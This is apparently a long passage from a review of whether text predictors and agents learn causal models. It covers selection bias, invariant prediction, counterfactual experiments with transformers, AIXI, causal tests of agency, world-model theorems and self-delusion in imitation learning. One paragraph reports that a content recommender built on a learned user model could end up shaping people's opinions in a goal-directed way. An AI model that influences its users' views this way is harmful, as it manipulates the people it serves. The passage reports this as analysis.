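Text can also be wrong about causes. Suppose setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 half the time, but researchers publish every experiment in which Y is 1 and only half of those in which Y is 0. Two thirds of the published experiments will then report that Y was 1. A perfect predictor of these reports will give a probability of two thirds that the next one reports Y as 1, although the true probability when X is set to 1 is one half. If some reports say that the researchers promised to publish whatever happened, a perfect predictor will also learn to give a probability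 of one half after those words. It would then contain the information needed to correct the bias, but it would still not answer every question about X with the correct probability.

The same applies to explicit causal claims. A predictor can better predict the statement "X causes Y" by learning who believes it and when they say so. Learning whether it is true helps only if other parts of the text depend on its truth, as the later deaths did in the case notes from 1750.

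### Comparing many settings

A text may reveal causes even without experiments if it covers places or times that differ in the right way. Suppose X causes Y, and X is more common in some towns than in others, but its effect on Y is the same everywhere. As before, Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time.

| Town | Share of cases with X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1, given X = 1 | Chance that X = 1, given Y = 1 |
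|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.97 |

If X causes Y and only the frequency of X varies between towns, the rule for predicting Y from X works in every town, while the rule for predicting X from Y has to change. If Y caused X and only the frequency of Y varied, the reverse would be true. Statisticians use this difference to find the causes of Y in a method called invariant prediction. They look for variables whose values give the same probabilities for Y in every setting.

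A related result, the causal de Finetti theorem, shows how the direction of causation can affect a predictor that doesn't know which town a document comes from. The theorem applies to documents whose lines could come in any order. Suppose each document describes cases from a single town, and the cause is present in 10 per cent of cases in half the towns and 90 per cent in the others. The predictor has read one earlier line, which gives only X, and must now predict Y in a case where X = 1.

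If X causes Y, the earlier line doesn't help predict Y. It is evidence about how common X is in this town, but the predictor already knows X for the present case, so the right probability for Y = 1 is still 0.8. If Y causes X, the earlier line helps because it is evidence about how common Y is. The right probability is then 0.90 if the earlier X was 1, and 0.64 if it was 0. The best predictors for the two kinds of world therefore make different predictions, even though nobody in the text has intervened on anything.

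Learning causes from text alone depends on strong assumptions. The frequency of the cause and the way it produces its effect must vary independently, and no hidden factor may influence both the cause and the effect. If the towns where X is common are also richer, and money affects Y, the rule for predicting Y from X will change from town to town even though X causes Y. A network might also learn the right forecasts for each document and still answer badly when asked what would happen if someone set X, because that is a different task.

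Experiments on forecasting numbers over time have given mixed results. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* measures how strongly a transformer's forecast of each variable responds to the past values of the others. Under standard assumptions, these sensitivities recover the causal links, and the method became more accurate with more varied data. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) tested whether another kind of network, called Mamba, could also reveal causal links. Multiplying two of Mamba's tables of parameters seemed to show which variables affected which, and early tests suggested that data from interventions made the method work even better, but both findings proved less robust than they first appeared.

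The second project looked for Granger causes, which are variables whose past values improve the forecast of another variable. A barometer is a Granger cause of storms if the data don't include air pressure. Such links help with forecasting, but they don't show what would happen if somebody moved the barometer's needle by hand.

### Answering counterfactual questions about new systems

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested directly whether next-token prediction can produce a causal model when the text includes interventions. They invented a simple language for describing systems of four variables, V1 to V4, in which each variable could depend only on earlier ones. Ten weights, each −1, 0 or 1, set how the variables affected one another and the constant added to each. That gave 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems, each with an arbitrary four-letter name.

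The researchers wrote two kinds of text about these systems. Data texts gave a system's name, up to two interventions, and the variables' values, including some random noise. Inference texts gave one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the exact answer to a counterfactual question about what values the variables would have had if somebody had intervened. For 1,000 randomly chosen systems, the network saw only data texts. The network was a 12-layer transformer trained on about 1.2 million texts in each of 300 rounds.

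The network answered counterfactual questions about the 1,000 systems almost as well as possible. Its average error in the predicted value was 0.016, compared with 0.017 for systems whose counterfactual answers had appeared in training and 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. The network can't have memorised the answers for the 1,000 systems, because those answers had never appeared in training. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined what it had learned about each system with a general method for answering counterfactual questions.

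The researchers also used linear probes to read each system's weights from the network's activity. Guessing would be right a third of the time. At the best layers, the probes were right almost every time for one weight, about three quarters of the time for several others, and half the time for the hardest. In one example, they edited the activity so that the probe read a weight as 1 instead of 0. The network's answers changed to the correct ones for the altered system, which suggests the network was using the information the probe had found.

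This is strong evidence against the claim that training on prediction can never produce causal reasoning. It is consistent with the hierarchy theorem because the data texts contained experiments as well as observations, and all the systems followed the same simple pattern, in which noise was added to a weighted sum. Within that pattern, the results of experiments determine the counterfactual answers. The trial in which a drug either did nothing or had opposite effects on different patients doesn't fit the pattern. The network learned how to use the pattern from correct answers about more than 58,000 other systems. Ordinary text contains plenty of "what if" reasoning, but much of it is wrong, and it rarely comes with a set of exact answers to learn from.

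### Learning how to experiment

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a network could learn how to find causes by training on descriptions of other people's experiments. A network that learned this could find causal links that were not in its training data.

In their simplest test, an expert program faced a new system of five variables, A to E, in each episode. It first set each variable in turn to see what happened, and then had to make one of them as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict tokens. The network never acted during training. In the systems used for training, D never affected E, even indirectly.

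The researchers then let the network act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E, and asked it to make E large. It earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more often than they matched simpler ones, such as repeating the action that had gone with the highest value of E, or relying on correlations. Another test had ten variables, with a cue marking the five that mattered. The network experimented on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination before.

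The researchers also tested Chinchilla as a base model. They gave it descriptions of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these properties determined which object won a reward, but the model was not told which. It could change an object so that it was the only one of its colour, for example, and then test whether choosing that object won. After a few such experiments, it had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different way.

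The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the correct property was always one of the same two out of three. Chinchilla could apply the strategy when the third property was correct, whichever one the researchers left out, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also chosen the examples by how well they worked for the other two properties. So a base model could use an experimental method in a situation its examples didn't cover, though it needed a lot of help.

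Explanations also mattered in a separate test, where the winning object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards couldn't show which property counted. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. Learning from text can therefore teach a predictor distinctions that it couldn't learn from the events alone, as long as the explanations are true.

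### Causes among words and causes in the world

Some reports of causal structure in language models refer to something narrower. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) interpret a transformer's attention causally. Attention is the part of each layer that determines how much a token's list of numbers draws on the lists for earlier tokens. They use it to construct a causal structure for each sequence, with a confidence score for that structure.

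The networks were trained on real games of Othello and chess, in which the players were trying to win, and tested on games of random legal moves. They were more likely to choose a legal next move when the method found a structure with a high confidence score. When they chose an illegal move, the method also failed to find a clear structure.

The variables in this structure are the tokens, which here are moves. A link between two moves describes how the network relates them when it makes a prediction. We can't infer from the link alone what would happen on the board if somebody turned over a disc. The experiments that edited Othello-GPT's internal board are better evidence about that.

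*Models with a Cause* also studies how tokens depend on the tokens before them. It proves that existing methods can recover a unique causal model of this process under standard assumptions, partly because the order of the tokens is known. But the order of words need not match the order of events. A novelist may describe smoke pouring from a window several pages before mentioning the fire, so a model of how words lead to other words may have many links that point from effects in the story to their causes.

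### Are language models "causal parrots"?

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that large language models can't be causal, even when their answers are right. For example, air gets colder as you go up a mountain. In a causal model of the weather, altitude and temperature are variables. A model of what people write could instead have the fact that altitude affects temperature as a variable. Zečević and colleagues call this a meta structural causal model, because its variables contain facts about other causal models. People who know about mountains tend to write sentences that agree with the fact, so questions about altitude tend to appear with correct answers. A language model could learn this correlation between words without any model of the weather.

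"Causal Parrots" (Zečević et al., 2023) conjectures that whenever language models succeed at causal inference, it is because their training text contained correlations between causal facts. The models would then just be reciting causal knowledge from their training data. The paper's tests suggested that the models of the time weren't even very good at that.

People can learn facts from what others wrote without merely parroting them. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have never studied a patient, and Pearl told Mackenzie that one can learn a lot about causes from books. The important difference between learning and parroting is whether someone can use the facts in cases that nobody has described. For example, someone who has only memorised that altitude and temperature go together might think that heating a hut would change its altitude, while someone who understands why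 mountains are cold can work out that it wouldn't.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network answered questions whose answers it had never seen, so the conjecture is false as a general claim about text predictors. Lampinen and colleagues make the same argument from their own results. But these experiments can't show how often a large language model recites. A model might reason about some causes and repeat familiar sentences about others, and asking it about smoking would not reveal which it was doing.

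This also makes many benchmark scores hard to interpret. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave correct causal arguments with high probability across a wide range of tasks, and did better than the best earlier methods. But unlike methods that receive only columns of numbers, language models can use the names of the variables, which may be enough if the training text contains the answer.

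GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and current models reason much better, so those scores are at best a lower limit on what models can do today. A cleaner test of text prediction would describe to a base model some experiments on invented variables with meaningless names, then ask about combinations of interventions that the description left out. Correct answers would be hard to explain as recitation of memorized text. Wrong answers could still mean that the model didn't treat the question as something to be answered correctly.

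### Circumstances that the text omits

What people write depends on facts, intentions and goals that they often leave out. In *The Need for an External Observer*, Corielli (2026) therefore asks when next-token prediction is a good guide to a particular situation. He distinguishes the true probabilities of the next token given both the text and its circumstances, the probabilities given the text alone, and the probabilities a trained model has learned. Even a perfect text predictor matches only the probabilities given the text alone, which average over all the circumstances that could have led to the text.

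Corielli's example is a source of digits with two hidden modes. In one, 0 and 1 strictly alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin toss. Coin tosses sometimes alternate for a while by chance. Suppose that after such a run the best predictor gives the alternating mode a probability of 0.9. It will then give the next alternation a probability of 0.95, since a coin toss would continue the pattern half the time. If the source is tossing coins, the correct probability is 0.5. The predictor's uncertainty is 0.29 bits, while a fair coin toss has 1 bit. Corielli calls this difference a sufficiency gap, and neither a larger network nor more text of the same kind would remove it.

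The predictor is right on average, because nine in ten cases that look like this one really are in the alternating mode. But somebody who has to deal with the tenth case needs more information. Corielli considers a signal from outside, such as a retrieved document or a person who checks the source. If the signal points to coin tossing and is right 95 per cent of the time, the probability of the alternating mode falls from 0.9 to 0.32. If the signal is right only 80 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 0.69. Coin tossing becomes the more likely explanation only if the signal is right more than 90 per cent of the time. The network must also have learned what such signals mean to use them properly.

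Causal questions are hardest to answer from text when the text omits something that affected both what a person did and what happened afterwards. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill, and a drug that helps everyone who takes it a little. The doctors give the drug to 450 of the severely ill patients and only 50 of the mildly ill ones. Their notes record who got the drug and who died, but not how ill anyone was.

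| | Patients given the drug | Deaths | Patients not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 50 | 2 (4%) | 450 | 45 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 182 (36%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

A perfect predictor of these notes predicts that 36 per cent of patients who get the drug will die, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The forecast is correct because getting the drug is a sign of being very ill, but it would be terrible advice about whether to give the drug, which reduces deaths. If doctors gave it to everyone, 22 per cent of patients would die, compared with 30 per cent if they gave it to nobody. A system that chose treatments and then treated its own choices as evidence of how ill the patients were would make the same error.

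More notes from the same hospital wouldn't help, but different text might. If the doctors wrote down how ill each patient was, the predictor would have to learn a separate death rate for each level of illness, which would show that the drug works. A report of a trial that assigned the drug at random would show it too. So whether the predictor's knowledge is causal depends on a detail the doctors may have had no reason to write down.

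A more general argument comes from *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026), which proves limits on how well anyone can infer what people mean from the words of an utterance alone, and checks them on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The limits hold even for models trained on trillions of tokens, or on images as well as text. For example, the words "nice work" may not reveal whether a colleague is being sarcastic. Context can reveal this, but the theorems leave context out. A long document often gives readers enough context to work out why somebody did something, so missing intentions are a problem only where the rest of the text doesn't reveal them.

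### When prediction brings causal knowledge with it

By the domain-limited thesis, prediction demands knowledge of a cause only when some of the predicted text depends on it and nothing else there gives the answer away. For X and Y, this comes to the following:

| What the text contains | What the lowest loss requires |
|---|---|
| Pairs of X and Y from one unchanging setting | Nothing about which causes the other |
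| Pairs from many settings where only the frequency of the cause varies | Forecasts that depend on the direction |
| Reports of what happened when people set X | The effect of setting X, as those reports describe it |
| Claims that X causes Y | What writers believe, and when they say it |
| Correct answers to many "what if" questions | The answers, or a way of working them out |

Developers train models on large collections of text that contain all of these, so a perfect predictor of that text would have to know a great deal about causes. The effects of dropping a glass or taking an aspirin matter in a great many stories and articles, so training rewards knowing them far more than knowing what an obscure chemical does to a rare disease.

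Better prediction can't teach a predictor an action's effect when that effect can't be determined from the text, because predictors that disagree about the effect may have the same loss. This is the case when doctors have given a drug only to the sickest patients for reasons they never recorded, or when nobody has described an action's effects and they don't follow from anything else in the text.

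A predictor that has learned how to experiment can also find the answer that way, but only if it is able to carry out the experiment. Observing a new system was not enough for Lampinen and colleagues' network when it could not intervene. Acting well in changing surroundings also requires causal knowledge, but theorists have studied this requirement in agents rather than text predictors.

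## What does acting require that predicting does not?

One way to find out what acting adds to prediction is to see what must change to turn an ideal predictor into an ideal agent. Ray Solomonoff worked out the ideal predictor in the 1960s. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) combines it with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to define an agent called AIXI.

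### An ideal predictor and an ideal agent

Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the text so far. It gives a text x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs count most. The probability that x continues with y is M(xy)/M(x). If a 1,000-bit program prints the digits of π, then M gives the first n digits a weight of at least 2^(−1000), for any n, so the total loss on them is at most 1,000 bits, even over a billion digits.

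Nobody can run this predictor, because no general method can determine what every program will print. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as a universal but incomputable solution to all passive prediction problems, which are those where the predictions don't affect what comes next.

AIXI does affect what comes next. At each step it takes an action a, then receives an observation and a reward r, which is a number. Let e stand for the observation and reward together. If the present step is t and the last one is m, AIXI's action is

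aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × W(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

W is Solomonoff's sum, except that the programs receive the actions as input and print only the observations and rewards. Each Σ sums over everything the world might return at one step, and each "max" picks the best action for the next step, given what has happened by then. The "arg max" at the front selects the current action that makes the whole expression largest.

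For example, suppose AIXI has one step left, in which it can press a left or a right button, and only two programs still fit its history. One program is 10 bits long and the other is 12, so their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2. In the shorter program, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. In the longer one, left gives 0 and right gives 10. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 2 for right, so AIXI presses right, although it will probably get nothing. If right gave only 3 in the longer program, its expected reward would be 0.6, and AIXI would press left.

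A predictor with the same two programs would make the same forecasts. If its input showed that somebody had pressed the right button, it would assign a probability of 0.8 to no reward. But Solomonoff's formula doesn't rank the buttons or search for the better one.

### A causal test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for whether a system chooses actions for their effects, since real systems don't come with a formula that shows this. A system is an agent if it would behave differently after learning that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

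Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the experimenters started putting the cheese mostly on the left, or made the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, going left would become the better choice. A mouse that had learned about the change over repeated trials would switch, so it passes the test.

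Similar experiments can reveal an agent's goals. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, a change in the ice won't change its behaviour, so the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese. But the result depends on which variables the experimenters consider. If they leave out the cheese, the method will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a thermostat. Suppose somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so on its own it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. The same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Their behaviour no longer adapts once training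 stops, but the training process would have produced different behaviour in a different environment.

A base model is a harder case because its output adapts only as the writer it is predicting would adapt, so it behaves like an agent only when that writer does. Suppose a shop uses a base model to finish product descriptions, and customers start to avoid anything described as "robust". The model will keep using the word, because its parameters are fixed and it receives no sales data. If the shop adds a note about customers' tastes to the start of each text, the model might drop the word, but only because writers who have read such a note usually would. If the earlier text showed that this writer ignores advice, a good predictor would keep using "robust", whatever the effect on sales.

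Including the training process changes the answer only slightly. If developers scored predictions differently, training would produce different predictions, so pretraining passes the test, with low loss as its goal. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the "critic", a component in some reinforcement learning systems that is trained to predict rewards accurately. This is a very limited kind of agency, because developers fix the text before pretraining begins and the predictions can affect only the score.

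Using a predictor can still give a system influence that its designers didn't intend. Some researchers had proposed that content recommenders maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that changing people's opinions wouldn't raise their score. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build these models from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions started responding to the content differently, the user model would change, and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, the system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

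### Adapting to changed surroundings

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the idea behind this test and adds that an agent must be able to represent how its actions relate to outcomes. Agents therefore have models by definition. Theorists have also tried to prove something similar from an agent's behaviour alone.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a decision-maker that sees some facts about its surroundings, makes one decision and receives a score. Before the decision, somebody may intervene in the surroundings, for example by fixing a variable, shifting its value or adding noise, and the decision-maker knows which intervention took place. They proved that if it makes the best decision after every such intervention, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score.

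The X and Y that matched 80 per cent of the time can illustrate the proof. An agent has to guess Y without seeing either variable, and scores a point if it is right. The agent knows that an experimenter will set Y to 0 with probability q, and will otherwise set X to 1. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is 1 is 0.8 × (1 − q), which is more than a half when q is below 0.375, so a perfect agent will guess 1 below that value and 0 above it. If Y causes X, setting X doesn't affect Y, so the chance that Y is 1 is only 0.5 × (1 − q), and the agent will guess 0 whenever q is above zero.

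An observer who knew nothing about X and Y could therefore learn the direction of causation from the agent's guesses. The observer could also calculate the strength of the effect from the switching point, as 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. The general proof works the same way, by mixing interventions until the best decision changes.

The theorem fails only under finely tuned conditions, such as when a variable changes how much the score varies but not its average. An imperfect agent yields an approximate causal model. As long as the agent falls only slightly short of the best score, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Weak causal links may then be impossible to detect. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out the best decision after each intervention.

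Despite its title, the paper covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings. This excludes a robot that moves objects but includes prediction, so the paper applies to a text predictor that gives the right probabilities after each intervention in a large enough set. But the hierarchy theorem implies that a system that predicts only passive observations can usually reach the lowest loss without being able to predict what happens after interventions.

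### Reaching distant goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that change their surroundings. In the theorem, the world has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

The goals are sequences of steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can see how such an agent responds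 to different goals can work out each P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. But an agent that succeeds even a tenth as often as the best one on goals with a thousand steps must have accurate information about the world. Rare events are an exception. When P is 0.01, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as about 0.015, which is more than P itself, so the agent might not know that the event can happen at all.

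The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and somebody who doesn't know this gives an agent a choice. The agent can press a red button and then pull the lever ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a green button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The agent can't affect how often the door opens, so it does best by pressing the button for the more likely result.

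| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The agent switches to red at k = 7, so the lever must work about 7 times in 10. More pulls would make the goal deeper but give a finer estimate, which is why the error limit falls as n grows. An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two chances are close, which makes the switching point less exact.

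This proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the world's rules never change, and that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. It also assumes that the agent reaches a minimum level of success on every goal used in the argument, which real agents may not do. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

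The agents in the two theorems need different knowledge. If X causes Y within the same moment, an agent can reach its goals knowing only how likely each combination of X and Y is after each of its actions. It needs to know which causes which only if somebody might intervene on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

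### Short-sighted agents and next-token predictors

Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action don't need a world model of this kind. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices put no limits on any of the probabilities. It only has to know which action is best. If it prefers lever A to lever B, for example, A might work 90 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, or A 3 per cent and B 2 per cent.

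The result about short-sighted agents doesn't show that a language model can predict well without learning how the world changes, as far as the predicted text depends on it. Although a language model predicts one token at a time, it has to give probabilities as well as pick a favourite. If a text says that somebody pulled lever A and the next token reveals whether it worked, the model reaches the lowest loss only by giving success the right probability. A model that gave 90 per cent when the truth was 3 per cent would have a much higher loss, even though the short-sighted agent would choose the same lever at either probability.

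The theorem about distant goals proves that agents which are competent at enough goals must contain a model of their world. It doesn't prove that anything with such a model is competent or has goals, so it doesn't show that a good predictor is an agent either. A road atlas, for example, contains what a driver needs to reach thousands of towns, but it has no destination and doesn't choose a route. To turn an accurate model into an agent, somebody has to add a goal and a way of choosing actions that serve it. Some safety researchers hope to build predictors without these additions.

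The theorem is more useful for ruling out competence. A system that lacks an accurate model of some part of the world can't reliably achieve distant goals there. The taxi networks that made errors after detours are an example.

Saying that an agent "contains" a world model is also a weak claim here. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, which the agent may not use to plan. Even a huge table listing the right action for every goal would contain a world model in this sense.

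Still, the theorem clearly improves on a famous 1970 result, which people often cite as showing that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its surroundings as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule. That rule might be to do the same thing in every state.

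*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions by allowing agents to act at random and to see only part of the state. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that pressed the red and green buttons with equal chance would always succeed half the time, which is at least half as often as the best agent, but we could learn nothing about the lever from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for the proof if the agent doesn't act at random. These goals offer only two sequences, such as having the door open r times in a row or stay shut s times in a row.

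The result for partial observation is surprising because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the theorem defines goals by the true states and sets no deadline. The agent can wander at random until it happens to pass through the right states, and it never has to find out that it has reached the goal. Its only real decision is the first one, between the two alternatives, and making that decision well requires knowing the probability. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were defined by what the agent observes, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the hidden world, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. The extension is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary agents, which people usually judge by results they can see and expect to finish on time.

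### Mistaking a choice for evidence

A system can also act without searching through possible consequences. Zhu describes a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as another kind of prediction. A network trained on records of skilled people can predict what such a person would do next, and a program can then take that action, which is how Maia plays chess.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed that this can go wrong even when the predictions are perfect. In a version of their example, one of two doors hides a prize, with equal chance. An expert has a tip about where it is and picks the right door 90 per cent of the time. A model trains on records of which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but never sees the tip. When the expert picks the left door, the probability that the prize is there is

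(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A perfect predictor therefore gives the prize a probability of 0.9 whenever it reads that the expert picked a door, whichever door it was.

Now the model has to pick a door itself by imitating the expert. It has no tip, so it predicts that the expert would pick either door with equal chance, and it chooses left at random. This choice provides no information about where the prize is, so the probability that the prize is behind the left door should still be 0.5. But the record now looks exactly as it would if the expert had chosen left, so the model treats its own guess as evidence and raises the probability to 0.9. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In their original example the expert is always right, so the imitator becomes certain that it will win.

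A bigger network or more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because 0.9 is the correct probability for the expert's choices. The model has to treat its own choice as an intervention. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, where the prize is), a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

after watching an expert: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

after acting oneself: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

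The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which measures how strongly an expert's choice indicates the hidden fact. After its own choice, the model should leave that factor out and learn only from what happens next. AIXI does this automatically because its programs receive its actions as input and don't have to account for them.

The error can also stop an agent from learning through experience. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A noisy expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If an imitator treats its own choices as the expert's, each time it picks a machine it raises the odds that this machine, rather than any given other one, is the best by a factor of 6. A loss lowers those odds by a factor of only 3, so the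 imitator becomes more confident in a machine each time it tries it and loses.

In one run of 20 rounds, this imitator chose the same bad machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. In another run it settled on a different bad machine, and in a third it found the best one. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and in all three runs ended up mostly choosing the best one. A few runs are weak evidence by themselves, but the factors of 6 and 3 explain why the wrong method gets stuck.

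The problem disappears if the model can see everything the expert's choices depend on. That helps explain why imitation works well in chess, where both players can see the board, though a player's skill and plans remain hidden. The right correction also depends on what causes what. A novelist who writes that the butler did it makes it true in the novel, so a model writing its own detective story can treat its earlier sentences as true. But when the model names the author of a real research paper, that doesn't change who wrote it.

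*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of that kind. A model that lacks information about who wrote a paper outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The text now contains the claim that Maxwell wrote it, and in the training data, people who wrote such sentences usually knew who the author was, so the model may repeat the claim and build on it. Ortega and colleagues suggested that self-delusion contributes to the false statements language models make, but they didn't measure how much.

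### Learning from one's own actions

Ortega and colleagues proposed a way to train an imitator without this error. The model chooses an action, which is added to the history. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability that the model gives to the expert's action. Because the histories contain the model's own actions, the model learns not to treat them as evidence about the hidden fact.

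This needs an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, not just fixed records of what an expert did. If the model opens the right-hand door but the expert in the record opened the left one, we can't tell from the record what the model would have found. A record of someone else opening the right-hand door doesn't settle it either, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues called learning from such records an open problem. For a system that both reads and writes, they recommended treating a token the model chose as a different symbol from the same token written by someone else. With two possible tokens, this makes four symbols, which raises the number of possible three-token histories from 8 to 64.

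Later methods do without the expert's help, but they have other requirements. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) lets the imitator explore and learn from this how to infer the hidden fact from observations, so that it can also infer the fact in the expert's records. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes other work that identifies when an imitator can match the expert exactly, but this requires knowing the causal links between the variables.

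Douglas and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, retraining the model on the results of its own actions. Their game was a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code were the same in every game, and the other five varied. The experts knew the whole code, so the records of their games never showed a wrong attempt. A small transformer trained on these records learned the ten fixed settings and guessed the other five, but still predicted that the lock would open. Retraining it on its own games, including the failures, reduced the divergence between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18.

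The share of games in which the model found the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. Retraining had taught it not to expect success, but not how to guess an unknown code. Learning from the experts still helped, since a network trained only on random actions found the code in 0.05 per cent of games.

Douglas and colleagues also found a different problem, which arises even if nothing in the surroundings is hidden. In a three-round game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. A predictor trains on players who choose at random, and a program then chooses each move by using the predictor to predict what a winning player would do. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart later. Two thirds of winners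 therefore started with a heart, so the program will usually start with one too. In effect, it chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random. But if it started with a diamond, it would win every time, because every winner who started that way chose two more diamonds.

Retraining on the program's own winning games corrects this gradually. The chance that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 in successive rounds. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process always approaches the best possible play in finite games like these, as long as every action initially has some chance of being tried. They also tested it on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. The model's average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds. The mismatch they measured between the predictor and its own play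 did not fall steadily, so the experiment supports the remedy better than it supports their explanation of why it works.

Evidence from large language models is less direct. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words from the list came up. The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurately the models added the next number, even when the researchers ignored mistakes carried over from earlier totals. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned at length before answering were unaffected.

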